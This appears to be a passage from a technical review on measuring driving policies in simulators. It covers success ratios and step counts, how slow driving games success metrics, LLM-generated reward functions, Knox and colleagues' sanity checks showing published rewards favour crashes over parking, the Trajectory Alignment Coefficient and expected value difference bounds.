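Wen and colleagues repeated each setting ten times with different random traffic. Without examples from memory, GPT-3.5 never completed a drive and lasted a median of fewer than five steps. With 40 stored experiences and five examples per decision, it completed almost every drive; the median was 27 steps with three examples and 25 with one.

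They then compared DiLu with GRAD, a reinforcement learning method, on a four-lane road. DiLu succeeded in 70% of episodes, and GRAD succeeded in 69% after 600,000 training episodes. On a five-lane road with denser traffic, DiLu's success rate fell to 35%, and GRAD's fell by 85%, to about 10%. Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so the near-tie on the four-lane road is weak evidence that the methods were equally good. The number of runs behind these percentages is unclear, because ten single runs cannot produce a success rate of 35%.

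Later studies still use DiLu as a baseline. On five lanes at density 3, where it had scored 35%, *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.7% for DiLu with GPT-6-Astra, and *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much stronger language models improved DiLu only modestly, although the random traffic and the stored experiences differed between the studies. The two studies' own methods, which also retrieve past situations, reached 83.3% and 72.0% in the same setting.

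### What the step count adds to the success ratio

Success steps distinguish a policy that crashes at once from one that lasts almost to the end, which a success ratio cannot do. The two measures can even rank methods in opposite orders. Bi and colleagues tested three older methods on five lanes at density 2.5, with 200 drives each:

| Method | Success ratio | Mean collision-free steps |
|---|---|---|
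| LimSim++ | 63.5% | 21.25 |
| DiLu | 59.0% | 22.15 |
| DriveLikeAHuman | 50.5% | 24.50 |

DriveLikeAHuman crashes most often but still lasts longest on average because its crashes come later. If a share s of episodes reach the 30-step limit and the rest last k steps on average, the mean is 30s + k(1 − s). Solving for k puts DriveLikeAHuman's crashes around the 19th decision on average and LimSim++'s around the sixth.

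A late crash isn't obviously better than an early one. A fairer comparison might divide crashes by the time spent driving. This gives 2.0 crashes per hundred decisions for DriveLikeAHuman, 1.9 for DiLu and 1.7 for LimSim++. The policies rank in the same order as they do by success ratio, but the differences are much smaller.

The same arithmetic, applied to the study by Guo and colleagues, shows that failed episodes lasted between two and nine steps on average in all twelve combinations of four methods and three settings. Crashes clustered in the opening seconds. By default, the test car starts at 25 m/s among randomly placed vehicles, so a policy may have to act immediately to avoid a crash. A policy that survives the start and slows down may have little left to do.

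The step limit also hides differences between good policies. Once most episodes reach 30 steps, the median is 30 no matter how many of the others fail. Step counts also mean little without the limit, because it varies between studies. A count of 30 is a perfect score in DiLu's test, but in a 40-step test it means the car crashed.

The measure's name also varies. Bi and colleagues call it collision-free steps, and *ADRD* (2025) reports it in seconds as average driving time. *SanDRA* (2025) keeps the name success steps but counts only collision-free steps that also comply with traffic rules, and it reports collision-free steps and distance travelled separately. Speeding could therefore raise a policy's success steps in one paper and lower them in another.

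### When a language model writes the reward

Success measures, unlike returns, let us compare policies trained on different rewards. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) needed such a comparison in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*. They asked a language model, mostly Claude 3 Haiku, to write a reward function for highway-env in Python. They gave it a description of the task and the simulator's code with the existing reward removed.

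In each round, the language model writes several candidate rewards, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each for 20,000 steps. The researchers keep the candidate whose policy performs best and describe its results, such as the collision rate, to the language model, which then revises the reward. At first the generated rewards did worse than the simulator's own, but after five rounds they did better.

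Comparing returns could not have shown which reward was better, because each reward has its own scale. In the paper's example of a revised reward, a car at 25 m/s in the rightmost lane earns the maximum of 1 per step. The simulator's reward gives the same car (0.2 + 0.1 + 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.87. Over 40 steps, identical driving scores 40 under the revised reward and 34.7 under the simulator's. Han and colleagues nevertheless plot the returns from different rewards on one chart, and write that the differences in scale are subtle and would not change their conclusion. Scoring every policy with one of the rewards would remove the difference in scale but favour the policy trained on that reward.

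The paper's final comparison used success ratio and success steps, with a limit of 40 decisions and 100 random traffic situations in each of three settings. Policies trained on the generated rewards did better in all three, and their success rate was 22% higher on average. The paper doesn't specify whether this means 22 percentage points or a relative gain of 22%. From a base of 60%, for example, the first would bring the rate to 82% and the second to about 73%.

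The comparison is much weaker as evidence of better driving in general, because collisions also guided the rewriting of the generated rewards. Each round favoured rewards that produced fewer crashes, regardless of speed. The simulator's reward was not tuned this way. Its collision penalty is a hand-picked round number, and raising it in response to the same crash figures might have closed part of the gap. However, the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the simulator's reward, which put the generated rewards at a disadvantage.

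Han and colleagues do not report speed, which would have been a useful independent check. Their instructions to the language model asked for high speed as well as few collisions, but the printed example gives a car no extra reward for going from 25 to 30 m/s, whereas the simulator's reward does. Some of the improvement in success may therefore come from slower driving. A measure that is not used in the rewriting can reveal such a trade-off. When the collision rate guides the rewriting, a lower rate mainly confirms that the process reduced what it was meant to reduce.

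### The slow-driving loophole

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does report speed, which changes how the results look. The researchers tested small language models on highway-fast, a lighter version of the simulator with three lanes, 20 other cars and 30-second episodes. In some tests the model chose every action. In others it only scored actions during training, and the researchers added its scores to the reward of an ordinary reinforcement learning policy.

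The speed score is 0 for an average speed of 20 m/s or less and 1 for 30 m/s or more. Each row covers 100 episodes.

| Driver on highway-fast | Success ratio | Speed score | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B chooses the actions | 94% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B chooses the actions | 72% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 steps | 79% | 0.64 | 3.61 |
| Reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B's scores, 20,000 steps | 96% | 0.43 | 3.26 |

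Gemma3-12B averages 20.5 m/s and never changes lane. Its success ratio is clearly better than that of plain reinforcement learning, which averages 26.4 m/s. But Anvar and colleagues explain that the simulator makes slow driving safe, because faster vehicles pull away from a slow car and the traffic around it thins out. The source code shows that the simulator creates all the traffic at the start of an episode and adds none later, so a car that falls behind can end up with almost no traffic near it.

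The prompt's instructions were to put safety first and keep to about 30 m/s if safe, but they also allowed slowing down when unsure. The researchers posed three test situations to see how the models decided. In one, the car was doing 25 m/s and was six seconds from a collision at current speeds. Both models held their speed, though a human would probably have sped up. In another, a collision was one second away and the lane to the right was clear, but both models braked instead of changing lanes.

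Crawling could be detected without counting crashes. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a behaviour from a policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of situations, with no test drives. One could collect a thousand situations with a clear road ahead and compute how likely the policy is to slow down in them. Thinning traffic could not improve this score, because the policy would face the same situations however slowly it drives.

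The default reward would probably rank plain reinforcement learning above Gemma3-12B, reversing their order by success ratio. If both policies average a middle lane position and their crashes come halfway through the episode, the mean return would be about 23.4 for reinforcement learning and about 20.8 for Gemma3-12B. Yet the reinforcement learning policy crashes about once every two minutes, compared with about once every eight for Gemma3-12B.

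Longer training shows the same trade-off. When Anvar and colleagues tested their reinforcement learning policy on the default highway, its success ratio was 63% after 20,000 training steps and 89% after 50,000, while its speed score fell from 0.83 to 0.68. A beginner plainly should learn to slow down somewhat, but the success ratio rewards further slowing without limit, even when another driver shows that it isn't necessary. For example, the driver in the last row of the table has a slightly higher success ratio than Gemma3-12B while travelling at about 24 m/s and changing lanes three times per episode.

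### Dense traffic closes part of the loophole

Driving slowly does not guarantee success. Qwen3-14B also drove slowly but still crashed in 28% of its episodes. In a merging scenario, where cars must join traffic, Gemma3-12B's success ratio dropped to 75% even though its speed score was only 0.14.

Bi and colleagues tested the loophole directly. Their method retrieves past situations annotated with principles from Confucian texts, such as moderation and empathy. To check whether this merely made the car drive timidly, they ran a control in which the same language model received ordinary past situations and a plain instruction to drive conservatively.

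| Setting | Confucian principles: success, relative speed | Conservative prompt: success, relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 93%, 84% | 93%, 57% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 86%, 83% | 76%, 58% |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 72%, 85% | 55%, 62% |

The study measures efficiency by relative speed, which compares the car's speed with the average of the vehicles around it and stops rising once the car matches that average. In the lightest traffic, the plain instruction ties for the best success ratio and gives the most collision-free steps, 28.33 against 28.12, but the car travels at little more than half the speed of other traffic. Success ratio and step count alone would give no reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

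In denser traffic, the conservative driver performs much worse by comparison. Bi and colleagues think it adapts poorly because it avoids lane changes and acceleration even when they would help. The timing of its crashes is consistent with this explanation, since at the highest density its failed episodes last only about five steps on average, too short for the surrounding traffic to clear.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a policy that had no instruction to be cautious. In 60-second tests on a three-lane road, one baseline, a reinforcement learning policy with an attention network, succeeded in 94% of episodes at low traffic density. It drove at 20 m/s and changed lane 0.06 times per episode, and the paper describes it as mostly passive car-following. Its success rate fell to 22% at medium density and 2% at high density.

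One remedy is therefore to test in heavier traffic, where a policy has to react well from the first second. It isn't a complete one. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, on five lanes at density 2.5, the order by success is still the exact reverse of the order by speed:

| Method | Success ratio | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| XMind | 90.0% | 11.65 |
| RESPOND | 83.3% | 12.94 |
| DiLu | 73.3% | 15.15 |
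| KoMA | 66.7% | 15.83 |

All four average speeds are below 20 m/s, where the default reward does not vary with speed. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between speed and completing the drive. Their results also show that speed is only part of the explanation, since on five lanes at density 3, RESPOND was slightly slower than XMind (10.61 m/s against 10.98 m/s) and still succeeded less often.

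### Speed, distance and a destination

The simplest protection is to report speed alongside success, as Anvar, Bi, Guo and their colleagues all do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) also reports both the collision-free rate and the average speed. When one policy is better on both measures, the ranking is clear. In the low-density tests by Shu and colleagues, their own method had a success ratio of 100% and averaged 22.4 m/s, beating the passive car-follower on both. When one policy is faster but crashes more often, the reader has to decide how to weigh speed against crashes.

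Average speed can also mislead, because a policy that crashes early has less time to slow down. Shu and colleagues warn that average speed means little when the success ratio is low. One of their baselines averaged 26.1 m/s at low density but finished only 4% of its episodes.

Distance covered within a time limit reflects both speed and safety, since driving slowly and crashing both reduce it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) uses this measure for highway driving and also reports how often episodes ended early, for example because the car left the road. The fastest of three methods ended every episode early and covered a distance of 130, while the slowest ended 34% of episodes early and covered 928.

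Distance still penalises crashes lightly, because a crash loses only the distance the car would have covered afterwards. In 40 seconds, the crawler from the earlier example covers 800 metres. The racer covers 1,200 metres if it survives and about 600 if it crashes halfway. Their average distances are equal when the racer crashes in two-thirds of its episodes, whereas under the default reward their averages are equal at 52%. Distance is therefore meaningful only alongside a collision count.

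A policy can succeed on the default highway by doing very little, because the road has no end point. Bi and colleagues added a destination and a deadline when they moved to a motorway on-ramp. They counted a success only if the car on the ramp merged within 15 decisions and neither of the two test cars crashed, so a policy that keeps waiting on the ramp fails. The deadline is a judgement about acceptable delay, but it is explicit, so readers can disagree with it.

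### Success steps and decision steps

A high count of success steps is good, whereas a high count of decision steps in the lane-change study by Wang and colleagues suggested hesitation or failure. A policy that stays in its lane and lets traffic pass can earn the maximum of 30 success steps on highway-env, but it would have one of the worst decision-step counts in the lane-change study. An early crash lowers both counts. That rightly worsens the success-step score, but if the average of decision steps includes failed attempts, the crash looks like a quick lane change.

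## Testing published driving rewards against what people would accept

Knox and colleagues compared published driving rewards with judgements that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Most of the rewards allow more crashes than highway-env, where a racer can crash in about half its episodes and still match the mean return of a car that stands still.

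Their survey covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020 and mostly in leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in depth, usually with help from the original researchers. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, the conditions that end an episode, the length of a time step and the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

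### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues turned their critique into eight sanity checks. Each looks for one problem:

1. The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless.
2. It ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
3. It accepts more risk of a crash than people do.
4. Policies can exploit a loophole, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress.
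5. It leaves out something that matters.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. The designers tuned it by watching the policies it produced.
8. The publication omits part of the problem's definition.

Checks 1 to 5 identify faults, and checks 6 to 8 give warnings that need a closer look. All ten rewards leave out at least one thing that Knox and colleagues consider necessary, such as the passenger's experience. They found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because designers had already noticed and removed any.

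### Rewarding a way of driving

Much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, which may be minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered. Policies learn slowly from such late feedback, so designers add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues, like two standard textbooks, generally advise against it: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

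In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function favors a particular way of driving. Some formulas add points for overtaking or for distance from other cars. Others subtract points for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on. One racing policy's developers acknowledged that it did not take the best path, partly because their reward kept the car in the middle of the track.

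The count of thirteen involves some judgement, and Knox and colleagues treat two more publications as borderline. In one, Wang, Li and Chan penalise distance from the lane centre, but a separate module has already chosen the lane, so staying in it is arguably the task itself. The 0.3 points AugAIRL earned for each sideways move are a clearer case of shaping.

Any reward with several terms involves trade-offs. If fuel and collisions are weighted properly, a policy that saves fuel but collides more often gets a lower score overall. But if the reward also includes a shaping term, such as points for staying centred, a policy can raise its score while getting worse at everything people care about.

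Some forms of shaping are provably harmless. The best known replaces the reward r for moving from situation s to situation s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a score that the designer gives to each situation. If Φ rises towards the destination, the car gains points by approaching and loses them by turning back. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting situation, which no policy can influence. Muslimani and colleagues proved that this shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two ways of driving if, and only if, both face the same starting conditions. For drives that end, Φ must also be zero at every ending. Eight of the ten rewards examined in depth contain shaping, and none of the eight publications discusses a guarantee of this kind or separates the shaping terms from the rest.

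Rewarding outcomes also has problems. A natural reward for progress is the fraction of the route the car covers at each step, which adds up to 1 for a completed trip. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, while another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The first earns 0.5 every time, and the second averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They suggest measuring how useful the drop-off point is to the passenger, but a car rarely knows enough to do this. For example, it may not know whether a passenger dropped halfway to a pharmacy wanted urgent medicine or a snack.

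### A crash halfway or a parked car

A car that crashes halfway along the route also collects half the points for progress. For nine of the ten rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare the estimated returns of a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. In the tenth task, crashes appear to be impossible. Where a publication gave too little information about route length, they usually assumed one kilometre.

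| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, following a computed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
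| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The article prints −515.71 for the crash in a crowd, but its formula gives −2,342, which also fits its later calculations.

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. Only the crowd and intersection rewards rank the two correctly. Knox and colleagues note that road safety standards don't apply to the racing game, but six of the other eight rewards still favor the crash.

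The original CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress. A car that is wrecked in a crash and thrown out of its lane loses about two points, nearly all of them for leaving the lane, because total damage takes off only 0.00002 points. If this happens halfway along a 1,000-metre route, the car still scores about 498 points, while a car that stays parked scores zero.

### How many crashes a reward allows

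Nobody can drive without some risk of a crash, so even a reward that ranks parking above a certain crash may accept too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, the success probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

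Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash. Each crash also adds the half route that the car covered before it, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For example, an invented reward for a two-kilometre route might give 20 points for success, 0 for staying parked and −180 for a crash. Then p = 180/200 = 0.9, or nine successful drives per crash, and the distance per collision is (9 + 0.5) × 2 = 19 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 20 kilometres scores better than one that stays parked.

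For the intersection reward, p is 0.835, which means about five successful crossings per crash and 0.11 kilometres per collision. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962, which means about 25 successful drives per crash and 1.02 kilometres per collision. The other seven rewards set no limit, because even a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than a parked one.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk teenage driver. They took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. The strictest, the crowd reward, allows 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, which implies that the teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres per collision.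 American law forbids drunk driving but lets sober 16-year-olds drive, so the risk society accepts presumably lies between the two.

The comparison is rough, because police reports miss many minor collisions and 20 metres of intersection is more dangerous than 20 metres of ordinary road. But the results are just as bad per trip as per kilometre. Few people would accept a driver who crashed on one in every six crossings, or on one in every 26 short drives through a crowd.

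The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. The crowd reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a parked car loses 120 points by the 120-second limit. With a 60-second limit, it would lose 60 points, and the indifference point would rise from 1.02 to about 3.2 kilometres per collision. That threshold is about three times as strict but still some 600 times more lenient than the teenager's record.

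To set a defensible collision penalty, a designer could express every effect of a drive in a currency, as Knox and colleagues suggest, so that the terms need no separate weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020 to price small changes in the risk of death. At that value, lowering the risk of a death by one in a million per trip is worth $11.60, which a designer could compare directly with fuel costs. A passenger's fright when the car brakes late would be harder to price.

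### Harsh penalties and the car that never moves

To require the drunk teenager's 2,000 kilometres per collision, the original CARLA reward would need a collision penalty so large that a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route returned about −2 million instead of 501.

The usual objection is that a policy cannot learn under such a harsh penalty. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it soon settles on standing still, which scores best, and never gets the practice it needs to improve. On this view, a lenient penalty is meant to help the policy learn, not to measure how bad a crash is.

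Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also point out that the right penalty for teaching depends on the policy's current skill, so no single lenient value suits all of training. A designer could set the true penalty at a level people accept, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. This plan is sensible, but Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that it succeeds.

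### Tuning by trial and error

All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained policy.

Tuning a reward by trial and error favours whichever learning algorithm the designers used while tuning. Suppose a team adjusts its reward twenty times until algorithm A drives well, then trains algorithm B on the final version and finds that it does worse. B might have done better under the fifth version, but the team tested only A on the earlier versions. Han and colleagues' highway-env comparison had the reverse problem, since the settings of the learning algorithm had been tuned for one of the two rewards.

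Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, since these only aid training. They may also revise the reward when watching a policy changes their view of what good driving is.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured how serious the problem can be in a small grid game whose true objective is known. A character must avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, but food and water are in different corners, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The researchers trained policies on thousands of rewards, then changed the learning algorithm or one of its settings and trained again. Some rewards that had produced good policies now produced bad ones, and the rankings of the rewards before and after the change were largely uncorrelated.

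They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same game. 68% overfitted the reward to their own algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended behaviour. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds the ratings up. For example, an expert might give a middling score to being hungry but not thirsty. 200 of these scores can add up to more than the character would earn by walking back and forth between food and water, so the best policy may be to stay at the water and keep drinking. The game uses only a four-by-four grid, so experts can easily make the same mistake when they write rewards for driving.

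### When the reward only compares policies

Wang and colleagues used their hand-written reward mainly to compare lane-change policies, and three of the five policies never trained on it. Some of the eight checks matter less when a reward scores policies that never trained on it. Such a policy has not learned to collect a bonus for staying centred at the expense of safety, so the bonus may still be a reasonable, though biased, sign of competent driving. The bias is that a policy scores lower when it moves over to give a cyclist room.

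The checks on preference order and risk apply in full, because they concern only how the reward ranks drives. Ranking crashes above parked cars matters even when none of the compared policies stays parked, because the same weights decide between policies that do drive. Suppose one policy completes 90% of its one-kilometre trips and crashes halfway on the rest, while another never crashes but always stops 60 metres short. Under the original CARLA reward, the first averages about 953 points and the second about 940, so the policy that crashes ranks higher.

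The objection about beginners doesn't apply here, because no policy is being trained on the reward. But harsh penalties cause a different problem in small tests. Suppose a crash returns −2 million and a policy crashes on one drive in 2,000. In a test of 50 drives, it would have a 97.5% chance of avoiding a crash and getting a perfect mean of 1,003. With one crash, its mean would be about −39,000. The score would depend almost entirely on whether a crash happened to occur during the test. A lenient penalty makes the mean more stable, but only by giving crashes too little weight. Counting collisions separately over thousands of drives, as Xie and Liu do, avoids both problems.

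Trial-and-error reward design remains a problem for comparisons, though less so if researchers also report measures they did not use for tuning. In most of the eight publications with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in depth, the researchers compared policies by measures other than return, and only three reported the return. This protected their rankings from flaws in the reward. But without the return, readers cannot tell whether a policy crashed because it learned badly or because it learned what the reward encouraged.

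### Measuring agreement over many pairs

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, which it describes as hard to apply by hand. Driving is too complex for anyone to inspect every situation in which a reward might encourage bad behaviour.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the second check from one pair of drives to many. It measures how often a reward and a person rank pairs of drives in the same order. It does not change if a designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or, when the drives have the same starting conditions, adds the harmless kind of shaping.

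Muslimani and colleagues apply the coefficient to their toy case, which has four options: a safe drive, a parked car, a certain crash, and a gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten. Their reward ranks the gamble above the parked car, whereas people would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

The same four options show the limits of the coefficient. The seven published rewards that rank a crash above a parked car would each score (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33, which looks like modest agreement. The crowd reward would score a perfect 1, even though it permits 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, because the gamble's rate of one crash in ten drives is higher still. If the gamble crashed only once in a hundred drives, the crowd reward would rank it above the parked car, and the coefficient would fall to 0.67.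 The result therefore depends on which pairs the testers choose. Every pair also counts equally, whether it concerns a fatal crash or a slightly late lane change.

It is unclear how many pairs are enough. In the grid game with food and water, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories, or 66 possible pairs, closely matched those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used up to 400 preferences from a realistic racing game, found that the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would train successful policies only once the set was large enough. The study's main experiments had collected only ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably helped them little. The paper also notes that no one has yet proved that a better-aligned reward produces a policy people prefer.

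### From a spaceship to a racing car

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards from scratch. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the return each landing earned under their current weights. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

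Policies trained on rewards from the six participants with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five participants without it. The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in landings is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were nearly 20 percentage points. Participants in both groups could have counted the agreements themselves, so the benefit seems to come from having the count in a single number. The game's default reward produced policies that landed on the pad every time.

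Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers automated the process. The coefficient itself is a count, which stays constant under most small changes to the weights and then jumps. This gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to improve. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

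Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep the function is near zero. Because each pair contributes at most 1 in either direction, a few mistaken labels cannot dominate the result. Under cross-entropy, the standard alternative, the penalty for a misordered pair grows without limit as the gap in returns widens.

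The researchers then tried both methods in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. In the first test, they wanted a reward for fast driving. They made 1,429 comparisons among 56 recorded drives, always preferring the drive with the shorter lap time, and let each method learn the weight on progress along the track. They trained policies on the resulting rewards and tested those policies with all 552 cars in the game.

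| Reward | Learned or default weight on progress | Mean lap time (seconds) | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |

In the second test, the policy raced against 19 opponents, and the researchers wanted one reward for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. They labelled 118 pairs using measures such as collisions and excursions off the track. The default reward sets both the collision penalty and the overtaking weight to 0.5. From the aggressive labels, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty close to zero and an overtaking weight of 2.7. The resulting policies collided and left the track more often than those trained on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher. From the timid labels, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. These policies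 had fewer collisions and finished further back.

The tests show that Soft-TAC can turn a consistent set of preferences into a reward that produces the matching style of driving. They are weaker evidence about what people would accept on a road, because the labels came from lap times and counts of behaviour, and no passengers or other road users judged the drives. The aggressive reward also shows that a high coefficient does not guarantee good driving. A reward that barely penalises collisions can agree closely with its labels if whoever wrote them preferred the drives with more collisions.

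## Simulations in which the true objective is written down

Researchers can measure how inaccurate an indicator is if they choose the true objective themselves. They write a reward for a simulated road, treat it as the true objective and hide it from the method they are testing. The method learns instead from demonstrations, for example, or from a simpler reward, called a proxy. The researchers then score the resulting policies under the hidden reward, which is impossible on a real road because the true objective is unknown.

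### Expected value difference

Studies of inverse reinforcement learning often report the result as an expected value difference, or EVD. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, give the formula

EVD(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π*] − E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π]

Here r(sₜ) is the true reward for the situation at step t, γ is the discount factor, π* is the best policy under the true reward and π is the policy under test. The EVD is the return lost by using π instead of π*, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The first term is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by EVD gives the same order as ranking them by true return.

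Jin and colleagues used EVD on a highway task from earlier studies. The road has three lanes, and all other vehicles, some of them police, travel at the same constant speed. The test car can change lanes and drive at up to three times the speed of traffic. Under the true reward, the car should go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when a police car is within two car lengths.

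To see what an EVD means, suppose that the reward at each step is the car's speed as a multiple of the traffic's, that γ is 0.9 and that no police are near. The best policy earns 3 per step, for a discounted return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A policy that drives at twice the traffic's speed earns a return of 20, so its EVD is 10. In the experiment, the slower policy is worse because the true reward depends only on speed and on the distance to the police, even though most people would rather share a road with the slower car.

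The methods learned from demonstrations of this driving without access to the reward behind them. Several assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to the police. Such a sum can reward speed and penalize being near the police, but it cannot reward speed only when the police are far away. The methods that assumed a weighted sum did worse than two that allowed more complicated rewards. Jin and colleagues' method had the lowest EVD and produced the car least likely to speed near the police.

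*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) used the same task to compare two established methods with modified versions of each. The modified versions had lower EVDs on the training roads. On new roads, their advantage was modest with one description of the traffic and disappeared with another. Even with the true reward known, the ranking of methods depended on the roads used for testing.

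Bui and colleagues also trained two of their methods on 1,832 trips by taxi drivers in Borlänge, Sweden. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so they could not compute an EVD and instead measured how much of each driver's route the learned policy reproduced. The average was 89.3% for the modified method and 87.6% for the original. We can tell from these figures which method predicts the drivers better, but not how much worse off either policy would leave the drivers or their passengers. In the police-car task, the loss can be computed exactly, but only under an objective that the researchers made up.

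### A bound from one demonstration

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) tried to bound the expected value difference (EVD) without knowing the true reward. Their method takes a demonstration, finds many rewards that could explain it, and computes how much a given policy would lose under each.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Without the second assumption, doubling every weight would double the EVD without changing anyone's driving. The calculation then has four steps:

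1. Work out how probable the demonstration is under any given reward. The chance that the demonstrator picks action a in situation s is exp(cQ(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then driving as well as possible. The number c expresses confidence in the demonstrator, and a high c means that the demonstrator nearly always picks the best action.
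2. Draw a large sample of rewards, in which a reward appears more often the better it explains the demonstration.
3. For each sampled reward, find the best policy's return and subtract the return of the policy under test.
4. Sort these losses from smallest to largest and take one slightly above the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples this is the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

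With 95% confidence, the policy's loss stays within the resulting bound for at least 95% of the plausible rewards. The loss may exceed the bound for the worst 5%, so the bound does not cover every reward compatible with the demonstration.

Brown and Niekum tried the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where the test car travels faster than the traffic and can leave the road on either side. The features record which lane the car is in and whether it is colliding. The single demonstration consisted of 100 decisions by a driver who changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road. They evaluated three policies. One drives safely and prefers the right lane, one stays on the road but ignores other cars, and one stays on the road and tries to hit them.

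The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column holds a simpler bound, which Brown and Niekum used for comparison.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from likely rewards | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| On the road but careless | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Deliberately colliding | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

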